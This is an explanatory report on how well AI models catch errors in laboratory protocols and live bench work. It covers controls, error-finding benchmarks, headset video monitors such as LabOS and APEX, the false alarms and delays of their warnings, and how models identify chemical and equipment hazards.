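A control is a sample whose result the experimenter can predict. A positive control should work and a negative control should show nothing. If the positive control fails, the fault lies in the method, the materials or the handling, so the experimenter has no reason yet to give up the hypothesis. Without a positive control, a laboratory might need several more experiments to discover such a fault.

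Measurements partway through the experiment shorten the delay further. In the centrifuge example, the experimenter could count the bacteria in the poured-off liquid. A high count would reveal the loss on the first day, in time to spin the liquid again. For the dilution, the experimenter could measure a purchased standard of certified concentration alongside the home-made series. The two would not match, because the purchased standard did not go through the faulty steps.

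Controls are much less useful when they share the error. Suppose a wrong value reduces every reading to a fraction a of what it should be. If the sample should read x and the control y, the experimenter sees ax and ay. The ratio of sample to control is still x/y, so the error cancels out.

OpenAI's project contains an example of such a hidden loss. A robot and human scientists each ran the standard DNA-joining method and one of GPT-5's modified versions. The modified version did 2.39 times as well as the standard one in human hands and 2.13 times as well with the robot. These ratios are similar, but the robot produced only about a tenth as many colonies as the humans with both methods. The ratios alone would not have revealed this loss, but the scientists also had absolute counts from people doing the same work. OpenAI doesn't identify a single cause, but suggests improving the precision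 of liquid handling, temperature calibration and the finer points of handling cells.

Controls don't reveal an error that affects only the sample. If the AI specifies a tenth of the right dose of a drug, both controls work as expected and the drug appears to do nothing. The working controls make this false conclusion look stronger. Testing several doses would help, since an effect might appear at the highest one. Measuring the concentration of the drug solution would also help.

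Intermediate checks can miss errors too, as the growth checks at Los Alamos missed whatever left two participants without protein. Controls also offer little protection against an error that pushes the result towards what the experimenter hoped to see, because people look hardest for mistakes when they are disappointed. And no laboratory can practically run a separate control for each of the dozens of values in a long protocol. Finding the wrong value in the text before anyone uses it would take far less time and material.

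### Can models find the mistakes?

Researchers plant errors in protocols known to work and test whether AI can find them. The results depend heavily on how much help the question includes.

The best-known test of this kind is ProtocolQA, part of LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks from 2024. Each multiple-choice question contains a protocol with a planted error and describes the failed result. Leading models of 2024 scored between 37% and 53% on the 108 public questions, against 79% for human experts. Li and colleagues report that by 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83% and two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 82% and 80%.

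Those scores depend heavily on the multiple-choice format. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on the same 108 questions, rewritten to require a written answer. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model than GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 41%, or 45% after an adjustment for refusals. A PhD scientist at the 80th percentile of a group of 19 scored 54%. The two sets of scores come from different models and test conditions, but a gap of about 40 points is hard to explain without the change of format. Recognising the right correction in a list is much easier than producing it without one, as bench work requires.

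*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) describes multiple choice as a concession that made grading easier. In its replacement for ProtocolQA, experts alter a protocol, for example by changing an incubation temperature, so that the experiment would clearly fail. The model then has to name one important error in its own words. The test asks for only one because models tend to suggest several changes at once. That habit might be useful to an experimenter with time to test each suggestion, but it makes a lucky guess hard to tell from understanding.

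Models have also improved on unpublished protocols, where they are less able to rely on memory. For TroubleshootingBench, scientists wrote out 52 procedures they had used themselves and invented three realistic mistakes for each. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that every model tested then scored below 36.4%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. A year later GPT-6 Astra reached 48%, or 63% with the adjustment for refusals. Since even a strong expert answered little more than a third of the questions correctly, asking a colleague does not guarantee a correct answer either.

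All of these questions start with a description of how the experiment failed. They are therefore good evidence that AI can help diagnose a failure, but weaker evidence about whether it can help prevent one, because an experimenter about to use a wrong value has no failed result to describe.

Other tests give the model only the protocol. BioProBench covers recognising and correcting errors and putting steps in order. In BioLP-bench, the model must find the mistake that would ruin the experiment and ignore harmless changes. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores of 12.5% to 25% for four models with freely downloadable weights, but all four date from 2025 and are well behind current models.

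The most detailed recent results come from Li and colleagues, who planted one error in each of 2,000 protocols. Models had to say which of four types it was and then repair the text. The repair score runs from 0 to 100 and gives half credit for a partly correct repair. Claude Opus 5, working without any special software, had these results:

| Planted error | Type identified | Repair score |
|---|---|---|
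| Wrong parameter or reagent | 79.4% | 61.2 |
| Missing step | 78.4% | 38.9 |
| Inconsistency between steps | 54.4% | 56.2 |
| Vague instruction | 47.4% | 25.3 |

Wrong values were thus among the easier errors to recognise, but a model that notices one may still replace it with another wrong value. The low score for vague instructions is partly unavoidable. If someone replaces "500 microlitres of buffer" with "an appropriate amount", it may be impossible to recover the original number from the rest of the text. The safest response is to ask the experimenter, because a model that confidently fills the gap is inventing a value. LabCompiler leaves an ambiguity for a person to resolve if the available evidence doesn't settle it.

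Results were similar for real mistakes. Li and colleagues collected 259 protocols from iGEM, a synthetic biology competition for student teams, and had experts identify the errors. After learning from 400 earlier examples, LabCompiler identified the type of error in 76.8% of the protocols and had a repair score of 55.5. Without the added software, the underlying language model identified the type of error in 43.6% and had a repair score of 39.5.

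But every protocol in these tests contained a mistake, so a model that flagged everything would not have lost any points. *BioPRM* (Shao, Ling and colleagues, 2026) also included correct protocols, which allowed it to count false alarms. GPT-6-luna flagged 75% of the faulty protocols, but also 43% of the correct ones. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 76% of the faulty protocols and half of the correct ones. Neither is its developer's strongest model. Qwen3.8-flash-next flagged fewer of both, with 51% of the faulty protocols and 10% of the correct ones.

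At these rates, most warnings would be false in a laboratory where most protocols are sound. Suppose 50 protocols in 1,000 contain a serious error. At GPT-6-luna's rates, the model would flag 38 of them and 406 of the 950 correct ones, so fewer than one warning in ten would be justified. At Qwen's rates, about one warning in five would be justified, but half of the faulty protocols would pass without a warning.

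False alarms become more likely as protocols get longer. The protocols in Shao and colleagues' test average between four and five steps. When GPT-6-luna judged steps individually, it wrongly flagged 8% of the correct ones. If those mistakes were independent, a correct protocol of 20 steps would have at least one false alarm 83% of the time. A small model that Shao and colleagues trained for this job did much better, flagging 80% of the faulty protocols and 9% of the correct ones. But its training and test errors were constructed by the same process, so it may do less well on mistakes that people and chatbots actually make.

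A protocol that is correct as published can also be wrong for a new experiment. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes 149 tasks based on changes that scientists had made to published protocols in real work. Models earned credit for dealing with the effects of those changes on later steps. Claude Opus 5 earned 59.2% of the available credit, and eight other models earned between 34.1% and 47.1%. Even the best of ten attempts by Claude missed about a quarter of the credit. The researchers chose difficult tasks and did not have experts attempt them, so the scores don't show that a person would do better. The scores do suggest that adapting a protocol remains a likely source of wrong values, including values that were right for somebody else's equipment.

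### How often models guess

A model invents values when it lacks a fact and answers anyway. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, measures this tendency with a general-knowledge test called AA-Omniscience. The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of questions that a model answered wrongly instead of admitting that it didn't know, out of all the questions it failed to answer correctly.

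The rate is easy to misread because its denominator leaves out every question the model got right. A rate of 60% would not mean that 60% of the model's answers were false. If two models were each asked 1,000 questions, one might answer 900 correctly and guess on 60% of the other 100, giving 60 false answers. The other might answer only 400 correctly but guess on just 15% of the remaining 600, giving 90. An experimenter would get fewer false answers from the model with the much higher rate. The chance of a false answer depends on both how often the model is right and how often it guesses when it isn't.

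It is uncertain whether a model's rate on such a test carries over to protocols. A general-knowledge question usually asks for one fact, and the model can answer "I don't know." Someone who requests a protocol expects complete instructions, and a model that would answer "I don't know" when asked about a single incubation time might still guess it as one line among forty. But the experimenter can reduce the need for guessing by attaching the manufacturer's instructions or letting the model search the web. Many parameters also tolerate some inaccuracy, so a guess of 25 minutes may work as well as the recommended 30.

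Even so, a laboratory choosing a model should find out how often the model guesses, particularly if the work involves unusual reagents that the model may know little about. The guessing rate matters less for silent errors with other causes, since a model that never guesses can still copy a centrifuge speed from a protocol for a different rotor.

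## When the AI misreads the apparatus or the step

Even when every value in a protocol is correct, an AI can give bad advice if it misjudges from the camera what is happening at the bench. Suppose a protocol calls for three washes before the antibody is added, and the model counts one wash twice. The headset then tells the experimenter to add the antibody after only two washes. The instruction matches the protocol word for word, so looking it up won't expose the mistake. The experimenter has to remember how many washes there have been.

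A misreading can also cause the system to give no warning about a real mistake (a missed error) or to warn about a correct action (a false alarm). Reducing one usually increases the other. For example, a monitor that warns at the slightest sign of a mistake misses very little, but it constantly interrupts the experimenter.

### What the model can get wrong

| Misreading | What is happening | What the model infers | Result |
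|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong object | The experimenter picks up the buffer, as instructed | The tube contains the enzyme | A false alarm |
| Wrong step | The second of three washes has ended | The third wash has ended | A prompt to move on too early |
| Wrong instrument state | A heating block is still warming, and its display shows the target of 37 °C | The block has reached 37 °C | A prompt to put the samples in too early |
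| Wrong intention | The experimenter is taking a wafer out of a machine | The experimenter is putting it in | A warning about loading at the wrong time |

Lin and colleagues, who built the APEX cleanroom system, give the example of a single picture showing a gloved hand, a wafer and an open chamber. The picture fits both loading and unloading, so the model needs information about what happened before to tell them apart.

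Intention is especially hard to infer because the camera doesn't record it directly. An experimenter might mistakenly leave cells in a solution for two extra minutes after forgetting the timer, or deliberately leave them there because they are still stuck to the dish. The two videos would look nearly the same.

Some of the experimenter's own mistakes are also harder to see than others. In *How to Correctly Make Mistakes*, Loginova and Keller (2026) divide them into steps that are omitted, added, substituted, done out of order, or done with the wrong details. They note that in first-person video, hands often partly hide a mistake, which may show only as a subtle change in an object. In a laboratory, the only visible sign of a wrong volume may be a liquid level a millimetre too high. The model has to detect an omitted step from its absence in the video.

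### How LabOS compares video with a protocol

LabOS's model compares the video with a protocol, which the user supplies or the software writes, in segments of five to ten seconds. Each segment gives the model only 20 to 40 still pictures, so it can miss a movement lasting less than a quarter of a second. Cong and colleagues report that in a gene-knockout experiment the system could flag incubation times that differed from the protocol and lapses in sterile technique.

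The LabOS team built a test called LabSuperVision to find out whether existing models could do this job. Seven researchers wore cameras or smart glasses during real experiments and recorded more than 200 sessions, most of them two to ten minutes long. They worked at benches, in tissue-culture rooms and around shared instruments, but Cong and colleagues don't say in how many laboratories. Experts wrote a reference protocol for each session. Five experts then marked when each step began and ended, noted the important parameters and labelled errors, such as a breach of sterile technique or a step of the wrong length.

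Four general models from 2025 tried to write out the protocol from the video and to identify any mistakes. Experts scored the answers from 0 to 5, and GPT-5 scored them separately by the same criteria. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 2.86 for writing out the protocol, while leading models such as Gemini and GPT-4o scored only about 2 for finding mistakes. The models were evidently better at describing what someone did than at judging whether they did it correctly.

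The team then trained its own model, starting from Qwen-VL, a general vision-language model. The training material combined LabSuperVision with annotated laboratory videos from FineBio and filmed demonstrations of procedures published by JoVE. The model first learned from videos paired with correct text. In a second stage, it generated several answers to each question and received rewards for accuracy, safety and detail. On the tenth of the material kept for the final test, the largest version detected errors with more than 90% accuracy and did better than GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

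Specialised training clearly helped, but the two results use different scales, so they do not show a rise from 40% to 90%. Neither separates missed errors from false alarms. The held-out videos also came from the same collections as the training videos, and the team that built LabOS recorded, labelled and scored much of the material. A laboratory with different equipment and habits could see a lower figure. Cong and colleagues also describe successful demonstrations on recordings of gene-editing experiments, including one in which the model pinpointed two mistakes. These show that the system can work on real footage, but they are too few to estimate how often it fails.

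### How APEX keeps track of the step

APEX divides the work among four "agents", language models with separate instructions and jobs. Before the work begins, the planning agent writes the standard operating procedure and lists the equipment and materials that should appear. It also sets how often the system decides which step the user has reached and how many recent frames it considers. These settings vary by procedure, since opening a bottle takes seconds and pumping air out of a chamber takes much longer.

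The context agent describes the equipment, materials and surroundings visible in each headset frame, and what the user's hands are doing. Its instructions forbid it from inferring what the user intends. A description such as "hand holding wafer beside open chamber" is useful whether the wafer is going in or out, but a wrong guess about which would mislead every agent that used the description.

The step-tracking agent identifies which step of the procedure the user is on. Its short memory holds recent frame descriptions, and its long memory holds a time-stamped record of everything since the procedure began. The agent takes the step it last identified, lists three actions needed to complete it, and looks for evidence of each. It moves on only if it finds the step complete. It then reports the three most likely steps, each with a confidence value between zero and one. The model generates this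 value itself, so a high value is not evidence that the step is right.

The analysis agent uses that step to interpret the frame. It records the relevant instrument readings, compares what the user did with what the procedure requires, and produces warnings and the next instruction. Its output also becomes the long memory that the step-tracking agent uses later, which could preserve a mistake. If the step-tracking agent moves on too early, the analysis agent will compare correct work with the wrong step and may add a false error to that memory.

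Lin and colleagues found that APEX identified the current step with 51% higher accuracy than general models, some of which failed to recognise the final pumping stage of an etching run. But each general model saw only one frame and the list of steps, while APEX also had the history. APEX's monitoring agents themselves run on a general model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, so much of the advantage probably came from the added context rather than better vision.

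The error test supports this. It covered four mistakes in reactive-ion etching, which takes place inside a vacuum chamber:

- opening the chamber before it reached the required vacuum
- entering the wrong settings, as in the earlier example of 100 watts for 10 seconds instead of 50 watts for 30
- starting to etch before the set-up was complete
- stopping the etch early

APEX averaged 96% accuracy across the four. It did 22% better than a version without the step-tracking agent, and 28% better than one that also lacked the analysis agent. A system can't reliably detect a wrong action if it hasn't correctly identified the current step.

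The 96% comes from a narrow test. The APEX team chose the mistakes, carried out the experiments and ran the evaluation, all on one process in Harvard's cleanroom. The test covered 14 scenarios with five trials each, and Lin and colleagues count frames and scenarios rather than people. They set the models to give the least variable answers, so repeated trials on the same frames mostly show that the system is consistent, and give little evidence of how it would handle a new user or machine. Like the LabOS result, the 96% is a single accuracy figure for every kind of mistake the system could make.

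### What 96% accuracy means for the experimenter

Suppose a monitor checks 200 actions, of which four are wrong. If the monitor is right 96% of the time on both correct and incorrect actions, on average it catches 4 × 0.96 = 3.84 errors and misses 0.16. It also raises 196 × 0.04 = 7.84 false alarms, so only about a third of its 11.68 warnings are correct.

Other monitors could reach the same accuracy with very different results:

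| Monitor | Errors caught | False alarms | Accuracy | Warnings that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 96% of the time on both kinds | 3.84 of 4 | 7.84 | 96% | 33% |
| Misses every error, rarely warns | 0 of 4 | 4 | 96% | 0% |
| Never warns | 0 of 4 | 0 | 98% | No warnings |

The monitor that never warns has the highest accuracy, because nearly all the actions are correct. Developers therefore need to report recall, the share of real errors that the monitor catches, and precision, the share of its warnings that are true. Precision depends on how often the experimenter makes mistakes. If a beginner got 40 of the 200 actions wrong, the 96% monitor would catch about 38 of them and raise about six false alarms, so 86% of its warnings would be true. An experienced colleague wearing the same headset would get mostly false alarms, and people tend to ignore a system that often warns them for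 no reason.

Frequent checks can produce an intolerable number of false alarms over an afternoon, even if the rate per check is low. LabOS calls its model 360 to 720 times an hour. If each check of correct work had a 4% chance of producing a false alarm, the wearer would get between 14 and 29 an hour. In practice, false alarms would probably come in clusters because consecutive segments look alike, and software can suppress repeats.

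### Results on first-person video

Researchers have tested error detection much more thoroughly in kitchens and workshops than in laboratories. These tests are still useful for laboratory work because cooks and biologists both follow written steps with their hands in front of the camera. *EgoErrorVQA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used about 1,860 clips of cooking, tent pitching, toy assembly and handicrafts, the last of which included electrical circuits and simple chemistry. For each clip, the model received the procedure and had to determine whether a particular step contained an error and, if so, which of eight types.

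| | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | 14.1% | 97.4% | 10.6% |
| EgoGPT | 66.4% | 2.5% | 7.5% |
| GPT-4o | 57.9% | 25.6% | 17.5% |
| People | 85.9% | 65.5% | 82.6% |

Qwen2.5-VL flagged nearly every step as wrong, so it caught nearly every error but accepted only 5.8% of the correct steps. EgoGPT, a model trained on first-person video, accepted 94% of the correct steps but caught almost no errors. It had the highest accuracy of any model, but answering "correct" every time would have scored higher, because about 71% of the clips were correct. Most models identified fewer than 4% of omitted steps, and no model recognised an equipment failure.

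These models are well behind current ones, but the task is also hard for people, who missed about a third of the errors when watching the clips. Some errors depended on details as small as which button someone pressed on a microwave, and laboratory work involves many small buttons and displays.

*EgoErrorVQA* also tested a method resembling the division of labour in APEX, in which the model found the relevant step, described the video and only then judged it. With eight frames per clip, this raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy from 12.8% to 19.6%. The order of work evidently helps, but it can't explain the whole gap between these scores and APEX's 96%. APEX also had a much easier problem, because it worked on a known machine with a detailed procedure and only four mistakes to look for, while *EgoErrorVQA* covered 31 different household and craft tasks.

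A system can score well on some tests by knowing when mistakes usually happen, without seeing them. Chen (2026), in *Speak When You See It*, examined a cooking benchmark on which the system has to raise an alarm within 15 seconds of the moment that people had marked for feedback. A timer that raised an alarm 25 seconds into every step, without looking at the video, scored 0.373 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. No published system had scored above 0.27. The timer would be useless in a kitchen because it interrupts every long step, whether or not the cook has made a mistake. A laboratory assessing a headset should compare it with a timer.

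Chen also tested current models on a second cooking benchmark, with a check every five seconds. Qwen3.8-Max, a large recent model, raised a false alarm during 53% of the steps that contained no mistake. Chen then trained a small model on pairs of moments from the same recording. Both moments were equally far into a step, but only one called for a response, so the model had to learn from the video rather than from the timing. It raised a false alarm in 7.3% of its checks on correct steps, against 18.3% without the paired training. About a quarter of the correct steps still had at least one false alarm, because each step involved several checks.

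The AI can also raise an alarm at the right time but name the wrong mistake, and the benchmark would still count this as a success. Chen examined 25 of the trained model's successful detections by hand and found that the model had named the actual mistake in nine, partly named it in three, and named a different one in 13. In a laboratory, if the AI warned that the tube was wrong when the real problem was the volume, an experimenter might check the tube, find nothing wrong and carry on.

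In *PROVIA*, Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) came closer to what a laboratory would want by first fixing how many false alarms a user would tolerate, then measuring how many mistakes their system caught. With one false alarm allowed per ten minutes of correct work, it caught 15% of the mistakes in cooking videos and 3% in videos of mixed everyday tasks. With one allowed per minute, it caught 84% and 21%. The 84% for cooking is less impressive than it looks, because a rule based only on the step number caught 83%.

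The mixed tasks are probably a better guide to bench work than the cooking videos. Their steps typically took about two seconds, closer to pipetting than the 43 seconds of a typical cooking step. Mistakes were also rarer, at 5% of steps compared with 32% in the cooking videos. PROVIA is a small specialised system, and a large model might do better. Still, its results show that how many mistakes a system catches depends heavily on how many interruptions it is allowed.

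There is less evidence from video of laboratories. *LabRobFail* (2026) tests models on recordings of robots in a chemistry laboratory. Four small general models detected whether something had failed with 47% to 60% accuracy, and identified when it failed with 6% to 14% accuracy. A robot arm moves differently from a person, so these figures can't predict how well a headset would work, but they suggest that small general models have trouble with laboratory apparatus even when no human hands are in the way.

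None of these tests included the strongest closed models of late 2026, which may make fewer mistakes, so the results don't set a limit on what live guidance can do. They show that a convincing test would include correct work as well as mistakes, count missed errors and false alarms separately, and use people and laboratories new to the model.

### Warnings that come too late

A correct warning can come too late to prevent the mistake. Suppose an experimenter starts adding the wrong liquid three seconds into a ten-second segment and finishes two seconds later. The server doesn't have the complete segment until the tenth second. If sending and analysing it takes another two seconds, the warning appears seven seconds after the last drop. With five-second segments, the addition and the segment would end together, and the warning would still come two seconds late. An addition would still be under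 way when the analysis began only if it crossed from one segment into the next, and the model would then have seen only part of it.

To prevent such an error, the system has to react before the liquid moves, perhaps as the hand reaches for the tube. But a reach may last only a second, and the experimenter may be moving the tube out of the way. An earlier warning therefore relies more on guessing the experimenter's intention, which is likely to produce more false alarms. Shorter segments would reduce the delay but give the model less information and require more checks per hour.

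Late warnings can still be useful in laboratory work, although *Building Egocentric Procedural AI Assistant* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues that detecting an error five seconds after it happens has little practical value. A warning that comes after the wrong liquid has gone into a tube can't undo the mistake, but it can save the experimenter from spending six more hours on a ruined sample and believing the result. Many mistakes also leave time for correction. The wrong etching settings stay on the display until someone presses start, and an experimenter who has chosen the wrong incubation time may have half an hour to change it.

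The delay before PROVIA's warnings varied widely between tasks. When Wen and colleagues allowed one false alarm every two minutes, the median warning came 9.3 seconds after the end of the mistake in cooking and 0.5 seconds after it in the mixed tasks. In each set, more than 80% of the detected mistakes drew a warning before the next step. This is often soon enough to repeat or repair a step, but it doesn't help if the mistake can't be undone. The 0.5-second median also covers only the 12% of mistakes that the system caught in the mixed tasks at that setting.

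Part of the delay in APEX comes from sending data to models on distant servers. Lin and colleagues suggest running the models on the headset itself, which would shorten the delay and keep laboratory video private. However, a model would still need enough video of an action to recognise it.

### What a camera cannot record

Some misreadings will become rarer as models improve. In *Ego-EXTRA*, Ragusa, Mazzamuto and colleagues (2025) provide evidence that first-person video contains a good deal of information that models fail to use. They had four experts guide 33 trainees through jobs such as repairing a bicycle and baking a tart. The experts sat in another room and saw only the view from the trainee's glasses, but could speak with the trainee throughout. The researchers turned these conversations into more than 15,000 five-option multiple-choice questions. Models given the video answered 29%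 to 41% correctly, when guessing would give 20%.

Besides seeing better, the experts could also ask when they couldn't tell which part the trainee was holding. An AI giving live guidance could do the same, and a question such as "Is that the buffer?" is less trouble for the experimenter than a confident instruction based on the wrong tube. But too many questions would become another kind of interruption, as the volunteers at Los Alamos found with ChatGPT.

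Other information isn't in the image at all. Clear liquids look alike on camera, so the AI can distinguish them only by their labels, which may be turned away or covered by a glove. An ordinary camera doesn't measure temperature, so a reagent that has warmed on the bench for an hour looks the same as one fresh from the ice.

An AI watching a video also can't feel whether a pipette tip is firmly seated, a cap has caught its thread or a cell pellet is coming loose, as the experimenter can. A loose tip may deliver too little liquid even when the dial shows the correct volume and the hand moves correctly. A better model can't recover information that the video doesn't contain, though it may learn to recognise indirect signs, such as a drop left hanging from the tip.

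The camera also moves with the wearer's head. If the experimenter looks down at a sample while a pressure reading changes behind them, the system has only the last value the camera captured. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this problem in APEX. Users have to look at the machines regularly to keep the system's readings up to date, which can interrupt the work the system is supposed to support.

### Reading the instruments directly

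Lin and colleagues propose connecting cleanroom instruments and APEX to the same network. Each machine would regularly send its status to APEX, so the software would no longer depend on someone looking at the display. They describe this as future work and have not tested it.

The case for reading settings directly from the instrument is strong, because a machine set to 100 watts can transmit that exact number even when glare or a hand hides the display from the camera. The machine's signals can also help the software track the current step. A message that the chamber has reached the required vacuum is better evidence of the step than a picture of a closed door, and it arrives even if the user has walked away.

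But an instrument reports only what it measures. A heating block transmits the temperature of its own sensor, and the liquid in the tube may still be several degrees cooler. A centrifuge can report its exact speed while holding the wrong samples. Much bench work also involves tools that send no data, such as ordinary pipettes and bottles, so the software still has to rely on the camera, the experimenter's answers or a code on the container. The code identifies only the label. If a colleague has refilled the bottle with something else, the scanner will still accept it, and the liquid may look right on camera.

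## Chemical and equipment hazards the AI omits or gets wrong

An experimenter can get hurt while following a correct protocol, even if the AI reads every step correctly. Protocols often leave out hazards because the writer assumed the reader already knew them, and an AI assistant's answer can omit them too. *Toward Reliable, Safe, and Secure LLMs for Scientific Applications* (2026) distinguishes reliability, meaning accurate facts and reproducible results, from safety, meaning the prevention of unintended physical or biological harm. Running a centrifuge at the wrong speed is usually a reliability problem, whereas a centrifuge shaking itself off the bench is a safety problem.

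### Hazard and risk

A hazard is anything that can cause harm, such as an acid, a compressed gas or a spinning rotor. Risk also depends on the circumstances, because it combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. A closed bottle of acid in a cabinet and an open beaker at someone's elbow contain the same hazard, but the beaker poses a much greater risk. As a rough formula:

risk = probability × severity

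Hydrofluoric acid shows why both terms matter. Cleanroom workers use it to etch glass-like layers on a wafer. It looks like water, and a splash of a dilute solution may not hurt for hours. Meanwhile, fluoride passes through the skin and binds calcium in the body, which can disturb the heart's rhythm and kill.

Suppose a cleanroom job involves this acid and a hot plate, with a 1 in 200 chance of a minor burn from the plate and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious acid exposure. The burn is 50 times as likely, but if the laboratory considers the exposure 1,000 times as bad, the acid poses 20 times the risk. An assistant that ranked these dangers by likelihood alone would put the hot plate first.

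### False facts, missing warnings and wrong priorities

The most obvious failure is that the AI states a false safety fact. It might tell an experimenter that acetic acid and nitric acid can share a waste bottle because both are acids. The two can react and give off heat and gas, and a tightly capped bottle may burst. An experimenter who suspects an error can check the laboratory's waste rules or the supplier's safety data sheet.

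An AI may also omit a hazard that it could explain if asked. Laboratories store cells in small sealed tubes in liquid nitrogen, and a chatbot may correctly advise thawing them quickly in water at 37 °C. But liquid nitrogen sometimes seeps into a tube through a poor seal. A tenth of a millilitre becomes about 70 millilitres of gas at room temperature, and in a two-millilitre tube the pressure would reach roughly 35 times atmospheric. The tube can explode in the experimenter's hand. The same chatbot might explain this if someone asked why people wear face shields when thawing cells, but a beginner wouldn't know to ask. Fact-checking the original answer won't reveal the omission, because every statement in it is true.

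The third failure is to rank a minor hazard above a grave one. An AI's advice on centrifuging samples might begin with gloves, eye protection and tidy cables, and mention balancing the rotor in the seventh line, after a hurried reader may have stopped. If opposite tubes differ by 10 grams at 3,000 × g, the heavier side pulls outwards with an extra force equal to the weight of 30 kilograms. This force turns with the rotor and can wreck the centrifuge.

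These failures need different remedies. Better sources can correct a false fact. To find a hazard the AI didn't mention, the experimenter can ask a second question, such as "What is the worst thing that could happen at this step?" That question may also expose a wrong ranking of the hazards, although an AI that ranked them badly once may do so again.

### What LabSafety Bench measured

*LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024), published in Nature Machine Intelligence in January 2026, is the best-known test of AI on laboratory safety. It contains 765 multiple-choice questions, some with pictures, and 404 realistic laboratory scenarios, from which the researchers made 3,128 open-ended tasks. In these tasks, the model has to identify what could go wrong in a scenario (hazard identification) or predict the result of a particular unsafe action (consequence prediction).

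Zhou and colleagues tested 19 models: eight proprietary models, seven language models with freely downloadable weights, and four vision-language models. The best scores came from three different models:

| Task | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | GPT-4o | 86.55% |
| Consequence prediction | DeepSeek-R1 | 85.85% |
| Hazard identification | GPT-4o-mini | 67.85% |

The gap of almost 19 points between multiple choice and hazard identification is more likely due to the difficulty of finding a hazard than to the difficulty of writing an answer. Consequence prediction also required written answers, but its questions already contained the unsafe action, and the best score was nearly as high as on multiple choice. If this explanation is right, the models' main weakness was in raising hazards unasked, which is what a beginner most needs from them. The scores are not strictly comparable,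 since each task has its own grading.

The results also support using AI for direct questions. People who answered without reference material scored 65.52%, about 21 points below GPT-4o. A chatbot may well give a better answer than a labmate about whether two chemicals can be stored together, though a safety officer with the right manual would be much harder to beat.

Zhou and colleagues found that the models' most common mistake was ranking risks wrongly. An overall percentage score can hide this mistake. If a test gives equal credit for each hazard, an answer that omits the need for safety goggles loses as many points as one that omits the risk of an explosion.

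The models in the study date from 2024 and early 2025. *Contextual Distraction* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, criticises the paper for this and treats the benchmark as more lasting than the ranking of models, which seems right. The scores don't indicate how a model from late 2026 would do, but the contrast between the two kinds of open task is a good reason to test hazard identification separately.

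### When safety documents make the answers worse

If a model lacks safety knowledge, an obvious remedy is to supply it with authoritative documents, usually through retrieval-augmented generation. Software first divides the documents into short passages. When a question arrives, the software finds the passages most similar to it and adds them to the model's context before the model answers.

Zhou and colleagues gave models passages retrieved from United States Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and World Health Organization material. Most of the models, including some of the strongest, became noticeably less accurate. The researchers call the problem "contextual distraction". The retrieved passages can be true and relevant, yet draw the model's attention away from the most important detail in the question.

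Suppose an experimenter asks how to use up a bottle of ether opened two years ago. The AI's document search is likely to return passages about vapour, sparks and ventilation, the usual subjects of documents about ether. The model then recommends a fume hood, a ventilated enclosure that draws vapour away from the user, and warns against open flames. This advice is correct, but the most urgent problem is the bottle's age, because ether exposed to air slowly forms explosive peroxides, and an old bottle may be dangerous even to open. Without the passages, the model might have given more weight to the words "two years ago".

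A laboratory shouldn't conclude that its AI is safer without documents. A general collection contains many true statements that have little to do with the current step, whereas the safety data sheet for the exact product is short and specific. Explicit rules can also help. In *LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026), a test of safety judgement from pictures of a laboratory, GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet did substantially worse without the written safety rules in their instructions. Those rules were the same for every task, so they didn't depend on a search that might return text with the wrong emphasis.

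*Contextual Distraction* recommends narrower searches, or a staged process in which the model answers first, then retrieves documents, then reconciles the two. In the ether example, the first answer might mention peroxides, and the documents could then add the rules for disposal. The proposal is sensible, but the commentary doesn't test it, and newer models may be harder to distract. A laboratory that wants to connect its safety manual to a chatbot can check whether the manual distracts the model by asking the same questions, about 50 of them, with and without the manual, including some in which one small detail changes the answer.

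### Judging danger from a picture

An AI that guides lab work live has to find hazards in camera images. Sun and colleagues tested this with 164 tasks at a workbench, a fume hood and a sink. A robot photographed each scene with cameras on its head, torso and wrists, and the models had to judge the danger and plan the robot's actions. The scenes ranged from harmless ones to severe violations, where the right response was to refuse the task.

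The models answered 1,439 multiple-choice questions and a set of "semi-open" ones. For the semi-open questions, a model had to list the unsafe factors in the scene, explain how they could cause harm and write a safe plan, which the researchers compared with experts' answers. The abstract lists 32 models, and the detailed results include these:

| | Multiple choice | Semi-open score | Unsafe factors found | Listed factors that were correct | Serious risks rated too low |
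|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained people | 92.0% | 87.3% | 84.8% | 89.6% | 5.5% |
| GPT-4o | 73.2% | 41.7% | 33.1% | 34.0% | 28.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 73.2% | 51.2% | 54.9% | 42.9% | 26.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4% | 53.7% | 70.4% | 41.8% | 32.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.1% | 52.6% | 67.5% | 44.3% | 22.9% |

The models scored an average of 32.0 percentage points lower on semi-open questions than on multiple choice (the drop is reported as 32.0%, but the published scores show that it is in points). Two small InternVL3.5 models raised this average because they scored almost zero on planning. Without them, the average drop is about 30 points. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro dropped by 23 to 25 points.

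Part of the fall comes from the change in scoring, since the semi-open score averages several strict measures. But people's scores fell by less than five points under the same scoring, so it can't easily explain the whole fall. GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet had identical multiple-choice scores but differed by almost ten points on the semi-open questions. A laboratory that chose between them using the multiple-choice test would have missed this difference.

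The newer GPT-5.2 found more than twice as many of the unsafe factors as GPT-4o. But fewer than half of the factors it listed matched the experts' list, and it rated serious risks too low slightly more often than GPT-4o. An assistant with both faults would give long lists of warnings that understate the worst danger. Some of the extra warnings may have been reasonable points that the experts left out, so the figures probably overstate how many were unnecessary.

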